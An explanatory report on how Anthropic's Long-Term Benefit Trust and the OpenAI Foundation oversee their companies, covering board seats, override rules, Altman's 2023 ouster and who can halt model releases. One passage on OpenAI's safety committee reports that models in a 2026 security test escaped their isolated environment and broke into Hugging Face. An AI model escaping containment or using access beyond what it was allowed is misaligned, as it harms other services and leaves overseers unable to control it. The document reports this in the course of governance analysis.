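Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust's authority over the board was meant to grow in stages, from a minority of directors to a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the design, says the company saw the Trust as a "modest experiment". At the time, the Trust held a small number of Class T shares with a tiny financial claim. Anthropic combined them into the current single share in September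 2026.

The first trustees were Shah; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; and Zach Robinson, who led an organization in the effective altruism movement. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Nobody replaced either of them until Fontaine joined in June 2025.

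The Trust was also slow to obtain a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, joined as its first director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Anthropic's charter has let the Trust elect four directors since February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its directors a majority. But Kreps left the board on 22 May, and loops still listed the seat as vacant on 7 October.

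The Trust had the right to a majority from February to early October but used it in full for only about five weeks. After Kreps left, the board consisted for the rest of that period of the Trust's three directors (Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the vacancy on the Trust's side gave him the deciding vote in any even split.

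The plan to create special votes for the founders would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Without it, selling shares to the public would have gradually reduced their influence over the three seats that the Trust does not fill.

### Who can override the Trust

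From the beginning, Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. According to the lawyers' account, the required majority was to rise over time because the company would have more experience with the arrangement and its technology would make a firm commitment more important.

Anthropic did not publicize the exact voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the Trust, but its charter set them out. The website AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written reference page, there were two ways to change the provisions until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares. The other required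 majorities of particular groups, including the founders.

By October 2026 the charter gave the Trust more protection. According to loops, it had no provision letting other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

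On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, but neither group can do so alone. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote on the Trust's directors, and the employees' Class E shares carry no general votes.

This changes who might threaten the Trust. In 2023 the obvious danger was that profit-seeking investors would gather a large majority and remove the Trust for standing in their way. That is now much less likely, because Amazon and Google have no general votes and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The people best placed to overrule the trustees now work at Anthropic, and the Trust is supposed to be independent of them too.

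Employees could side with or against the Trust. Many own shares and would lose money if the Trust stopped a profitable product, but they also work more closely with the models than outside investors do and may be the first to notice a danger. The Trust's security depends on how large a majority of employees must support an override and how easily the founders could win them over during a crisis.

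### If the Trust wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei as chief executive but the founders wanted him to stay, the trustees could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to rely on the board, where four of seven votes are enough to remove him.

If all four of the Trust's seats are full and those directors agree with the trustees, the board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. The founders' special share cannot prevent this. However, he would remain a director because the general vote fills his seat, so his successor would answer to a board that included both him and Daniela Amodei.

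The Trust's directors might disagree with the trustees. They owe their duties to Anthropic and must use their own judgement, so they cannot simply follow the trustees' instructions. The Trust could remove them and elect people who share its view, but recruiting directors for one of the world's most valuable companies takes time, and one of the seats needs the additional approval. While that seat is empty, the board could split three to three. If the old charter's tie-break still applied and covered such a decision, Amodei could use it to keep his job.

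The founders' best response to a dismissal would be to seek the employees' support for overruling the Trust. Four of the seven founders would have to agree to use the Class F share in this way. OpenAI's experience suggests that staff can move fast. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft over Altman's dismissal. They had no vote on the matter, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote as well as threaten to leave.

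If the employees refused, the founders would have no other formal way to reverse the decision. So in a dispute between a determined Trust and united founders, the employees would probably decide who runs Anthropic. Trustees who could show that they dismissed the chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result would have a good chance of keeping the employees' support. OpenAI's directors struggled to explain their decision, and trustees who could not explain theirs would probably lose.

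### Whether the Trust is strong and independent enough

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch, 2024) argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The Trust has elected several directors, has the right to fill most of the board, and is much better protected from outside investors. But electing respected executives is a weak test of its power. A decision that the founders oppose would be a harder test, and employees could still help the founders win that dispute.

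AI Lab Watch was also concerned about a clause in the trust agreement that lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake, "enforce" the Trust. If that meant telling trustees what to do, it would undermine their independence. A more innocent explanation is that someone needs the right to sue trustees who break the Trust's rules, because the Trust serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue. On that reading, the clause matters only if the trustees misbehave. AI Lab Watch could not see the clause's wording, which would settle which reading is right.

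In October 2026, four days before Anthropic made its filing public, Francis reported that the company still had not disclosed the rules that govern the Trust. The prospectus then described how trustees choose their successors, how long they serve and what they have no authority to do. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in a prospectus, so this account is more credible than a blog post. But it is only a summary, and the outcome of a dispute could depend on a definition or exception in the agreement that the summary leaves out.

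Vacancies have weakened the Trust more clearly than any known clause. It had only three trustees for more than a year after Christiano left, and an empty board seat left it without its board majority for months in 2026. When there are four trustees, a two-to-two split can also block the appointment of a fifth. Nothing suggests that the founders kept these seats empty, and it may be hard to find people with the right knowledge, no financial interest and enough time. But the Trust would not be much help in an emergency if it took months to replace a director.

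Critics also question how independent the trustees are from the founders. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they and their successors choose later ones. The nominating committee's right to advance notice gives Daniela Amodei a chance to object before an appointment, but a majority of trustees can go ahead anyway. Informal influence is harder to rule out, because trustees get much of their information about Anthropic's models from the company and are likely to choose colleagues who can work with its leaders.

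The trustees' expertise is another weak point. Anthropic's filing describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at the listing had backgrounds in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Unlike Christiano, none is primarily an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

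The lack of specialists would matter less if trustees only had to pick capable directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience running a company that must prove its products safe before selling them. But neither is an AI safety specialist, so both the trustees and these directors need others to interpret technical evidence for them. Independent evaluators embedded at Anthropic might help if their findings reach the board in time.

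A stronger and more expert Trust would also carry risks. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, gave Fortune the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and said that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. After a political dispute over the brand, seven American states divested pension holdings worth almost $1 billion.

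Anthropic's override protects against trustees who act recklessly or make a serious mistake, but it could also defeat trustees who are right. Raising the majority required for an override would protect both kinds of trustee. Asking employees to agree to an override is a reasonable compromise, because they know more than shareholders about whether a safety concern is real. It would work better if employees could vote in secret and hear the trustees' evidence first.

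Even a secure Trust may do little to slow Anthropic down if the company's directors think that slowing down alone would be futile. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats using AI to speed up its AI research as central to its business, and says it would lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concludes from the filing that the company will not pace its development on its own, but wants the whole industry to do so. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, and the Trust can replace most of the directors, but neither protects the company from competition with OpenAI or Google.

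## OpenAI's nonprofit parent

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint its company's entire board and owns about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise it because it is a charity. They can sue directors who neglect its mission.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

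OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Co-founder Elon Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management, and investors' profits were capped. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use.

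New investors wanted OpenAI to remove its profit caps. In late 2024, several of them provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company, according to The Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit kept a minority stake and funded work in health care, education and science.

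OpenAI needed more than its own board's approval to restructure, because a charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted another. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, opposed the plan. It argued in *An Open Letter* (April 2025) that giving up control would itself breach the nonprofit's duty to the public.

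OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributes the change to pressure from her office and Bonta's. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) accused critics of "serious misconceptions" and presented nonprofit control as simply continuing. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a takeover by Musk. In February the *Financial Times* had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose.

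The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the earlier one and the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
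| Nonprofit's control | Management of the company | A minority shareholder's votes | Choice of directors; approval of safety decisions |
| Mission before profit | On all decisions | Not required | On safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |

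The nonprofit has much more power than it would have had under the 2024 plan, but less than it had before. It is harder to tell whether the nonprofit gained financially, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the size of the right to more shares. The caps would have mattered most if AGI had made OpenAI enormously profitable. Nearly all the gains would then have gone to the nonprofit, whereas now most of them would go to other shareholders.

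### How the Class N shares work

The Foundation's common stock gives it an economic interest of about 26%. Its Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, and the power to remove them at any time. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors even if it sold all its common stock, or if OpenAI issued more and reduced the Foundation's economic interest.

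Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the conversion, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. If votes are proportional to ownership and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it (66.7 / 74), which would be impossible without Microsoft.

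The Foundation would choose the replacement for any director the shareholders removed, so shareholders cannot use removal to install their own candidates. But they could remove a director for putting safety before revenue. If the Foundation sold its common stock, the buyers might vote for such a removal. The stake therefore helps protect the board, even though the Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on it.

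The Foundation also has veto rights, which the California Attorney General (2025) sets out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- sell itself or its material assets;
- change its mission;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some stock issued in acquisitions;
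- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These rights do not let the Foundation run the business. If it objected to a lobbying campaign or the price of a product, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them, whereas the old nonprofit could give the company an order.

### What the attorneys general required

The most important of the 20 commitments Bonta and Jennings secured concerns safety. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter replaces the usual PBC balancing duty with a requirement that directors consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. A director who votes to hold back a dangerous model therefore does not have to show that the delay fairly balances the mission against those interests.

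The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not explained what else counts as safety or security. A military contract or a decision to speed up research might qualify. Directors can also disagree about what the mission requires. A director could vote for a risky release without giving any weight to profit, because they believe humanity will be safer if OpenAI reaches AGI before a careless rival does.

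The committee can require changes to how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can halt a release even when Altman judges the model safe and the company's own risk limits would allow it. The California agreement also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety actions. It is less clear how far the committee's authority extends beyond releases, because OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's role.

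When the conversion was announced, some critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use such powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). There is now a little evidence from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reports. But OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever made the company give up something it badly wanted.

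The power to halt a release also does little to prevent harm from a model that OpenAI is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, so it could have demanded tighter controls, but only if it knew about the earlier warning signs, some of which OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about those signs.

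The agreements give the committee good formal access to information. Its chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything the directors receive, plus any additional safety information shared with them. The company must also give the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

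The Foundation therefore has the right to get expert help for the committee. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. Even so, part-time directors will struggle to challenge a company's technical judgement without their own experts.

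Other commitments mostly make OpenAI easier to supervise. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Most of its directors must be independent, although the board decides who qualifies. OpenAI must also publish its Charter, a statement of principles in which it promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

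### What could end these powers

The California agreement sets no expiry date for the Class N shares, so the Foundation keeps its control for as long as it holds them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

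The agreement does not require Bonta's consent for these changes. To stop one, he would probably have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the charity or that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case, although the period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.

The committee's powers come from a resolution of the Foundation's board and a contract, which are easier to amend than a charter. OpenAI has to tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It also agreed that the committee would keep its power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the agreement. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. A future attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could consent, but Delaware's conditions are separate.

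Almost every formal way to weaken the Foundation's control thus requires the cooperation of its own board. The directors choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and no shareholders elect them, so the arrangement's independence depends on how independent the directors are.

### Directors who sit on both boards

At the conversion, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. In September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's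 board.

Directors with both roles have to supervise themselves. They might approve an aggressive schedule as company directors, then have to decide as Foundation directors whether the people who approved it should keep their seats. The attorneys general required annual training on the different duties of the two roles, which may help directors notice the conflict but cannot remove it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. If that is right, the Class N shares mainly protect management from other shareholders, much as extra votes protect a founder.

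Kolter and Christiano are the exceptions, and both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, a member of the committee, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, and will stay out of all model evaluations and OpenAI matters there, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

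Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation a second director with no seat on the company's board, a step the attorneys general had required by late October 2026. It also gave OpenAI's oversight body more expertise in AI safety than Anthropic's trustees have, though Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company they oversee.

Kolter and Christiano can still be outvoted. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the committee had four members after the conversion. Kolter was then the only director who served on the Foundation's board alone, so the other three must have sat on both boards. If all three have stayed, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two, and one of them would have to agree before the committee could halt a release.

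Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish little.

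### A charity that grows rich with the company

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes. This included about $140 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

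At the end of 2025, a safety decision that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion in equity, more than 30 times what it gave away that year. The Foundation's directors cannot keep its money for themselves, so their temptation differs from an ordinary investor's. They may sincerely believe that a few billion dollars more for medical research is worth a small risk. But because the Foundation is a stockholder, the mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider its financial interest in safety decisions.

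The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. It may also reward risk-taking, because the warrant yields extra shares after a huge success but nothing after either a near miss or a complete failure. Because the date is so distant, though, the warrant probably has little effect on whether a particular model comes out this month or next.

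The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling common stock, and it would still appoint the board. It would give up some future gains and some of its protection against other shareholders removing directors. That could be a good trade for a charity whose most important job may be to say no to the company that is its largest investment.

### Musk's lawsuit over the conversion

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he asked the court to undo the reorganization, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

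On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019, according to the Daily Journal.

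The jurors decided the case on timing, so they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place but did not establish that the conversion was lawful.

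Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings.

### California's inquiries and the planned listing

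The attorneys general can still act against the Foundation. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (July 2026) reported in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request. This means that Bonta's scrutiny continued after the conversion, though it does not mean that OpenAI has broken its commitments.

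Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations. The coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's stock market listing until the company fully discloses the risks of its governance. It says many investors do not realize that a charity controls the board and has to put its mission before the share price. It also objects that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions".

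The coalition wants to preserve charitable control for the public's sake, but it presents that control as a financial risk because the Commission's job is to protect investors. Fuller disclosure would help investors understand when the Foundation can sacrifice their profits and help the public judge whether it can do so in practice.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the coalition's letter. It told earlier critics that the nonprofit had always controlled the business and would continue to. It did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

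OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026, and reports in September said it would list in 2027 or sooner. Aguilar and Bracy say the company could be worth as much as $1 trillion. Listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to give new shareholders a vote on directors, except through the stock exempted for acquisitions. If the Foundation kept its Class N rights, OpenAI would probably be a controlled company under stock exchange rules. The exemptions that come with that status would matter less than at Anthropic, because the California agreement already requires OpenAI to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nominating committees.

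Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after a public listing. A prospectus would have to describe the Foundation's control, so it may reveal more about the Foundation's powers than the attorneys general have so far required OpenAI to publish.

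## Whether a board can overrule management in practice

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board had similar powers in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board's legal position was strong. The nonprofit controlled the business and had no shareholders, so investors could not vote its directors out. In a nonprofit like OpenAI, usually only directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit's board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Musk's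 lawyers paid Schizer to testify as an expert, but OpenAI's critics and defenders agree on this point.

Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

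Over the weekend, executives pressed the board to take Altman back. It refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called for changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

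By then most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, puts the number of signers at more than 700.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who began to pull out after the dismissal. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

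On 21 November the two sides agreed on terms. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an outside review of the events. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's new directors, but its executives discussed candidates with Altman by text message. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief, according to GeekWire's *New filings reveal who Microsoft favored and opposed for OpenAI’s board*.

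The law firm WilmerHale finished its review for the new board in March 2024. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then regained his board seat. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind these findings.

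### What sworn testimony has added

Much of what is now known about the board's reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on LessWrong.

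The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the others involved. One passage concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

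Other witnesses supported the general complaint. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's trial coverage for The Verge. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

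McCauley's point makes the review's distinction between trust and safety less reassuring. Part-time directors learn about a model's risks mainly from executives, so if they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

Sutskever also described a call that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Toner publicly disputed his account of the directors' views and denied arranging the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

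### Why the board lost

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the OpenAI board's defeat to what it calls "superstakeholders": employees and suppliers who have a stake in the company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders can only sell their shares or complain. OpenAI's researchers could stop the research, and Microsoft could hire them and provide the computers they needed. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

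Some employees signed for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A news report of her testimony, reposted by SarkariForms, quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Even employees who shared the board's worries had a reason to sign once they expected most of their colleagues to leave.

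The directors also did a poor job of winning support. Courthouse News reports that Nadella testified he could not get clear answers about their reasons and called the episode "amateur city". Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Murati, the board's choice as interim leader, talked with Altman about a possible return while privately supporting his removal, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a machine-written summary of the evidence.

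These explanations are compatible. The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. Because the board stayed silent, undecided employees heard only Altman's side. Better preparation by the board might have persuaded some of them, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the financial loss.

### When using the power destroys the company

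A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make employees, investors or cloud providers stay. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Investors can fund another company, and a cloud provider can let another customer use its chips. If enough of them leave, the board controls very little, and the work it worried about continues under someone with fewer restrictions.

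Two weeks after Altman's return, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his team amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to a review of his article by Matteo Gatti on the legal website Jotwell.

Whether the directors should give in depends on how much of the company would leave and where it would go. Suppose a fraction d of its capability would leave. Let g be the benefit of better leadership for each unit of capability that stays, and h the harm from each unit that moves to a less careful company. The dismissal does more good than harm only if

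(1 − d) × g > d × h,

so g must be more than d / (1 − d) times as large as h. If 700 of 770 employees would leave, and headcount is a fair measure of capability, the benefit per unit has to be over ten times the harm. If only a fifth would leave, a benefit just over a quarter of the harm is enough.

The threat that a company will be destroyed has no force against directors who would accept that outcome. Executives told OpenAI's board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. A board divided on this question will struggle to hold out against the threat.

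Safety laws that apply to every developer would weaken the threat by reducing h, because employees could not escape the restrictions by changing jobs. Several other measures would reduce d:

- **Pay that depends less on one deal.** Employees who can sell shares regularly have less to lose when a crisis interrupts a particular sale. Salaries would also help, but young companies rarely have enough cash to replace shares.
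- **Pay linked to safety.** A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years may not worry about a danger that appears in ten.
- **More than one supplier of computing power.** A single cloud company could then not shut down the work or offer the only practical place to continue it.
- **A prepared board.** Directors could verify the evidence themselves, secure a committed successor, and explain their decision to employees on the first day.

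OpenAI's growth may also help the board, since no rival could easily take on the thousands of people it now employs in a weekend. But losing a few dozen leading researchers could cause much of the damage that a mass departure would.

### Who has the final say over a release

The question of who can stop a particular model comes up more often than the dismissal of a chief executive, which is an extreme step. The companies answer it in safety frameworks, which they write and can revise themselves. The entries below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta come from versions published in October 2024 or February 2025, and later revisions may differ.

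| Developer | Who approves a release | Who can overrule a decision to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternate, after advice from an internal safety group | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Trust before going ahead | The board, under its general authority |
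| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | A leadership team | Zuckerberg as chief executive, or a board whose members he can replace |

At all four companies, insiders make the initial decision about a release. Only OpenAI has a separate body with an explicit right to halt one. When OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee independent in 2024, it said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay them, as Peters reported for The Verge.

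Anthropic's trustees would learn of a release beforehand but could not forbid it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The test is also good for the other companies, because a rule that allows executives to delay a model does not require them to.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

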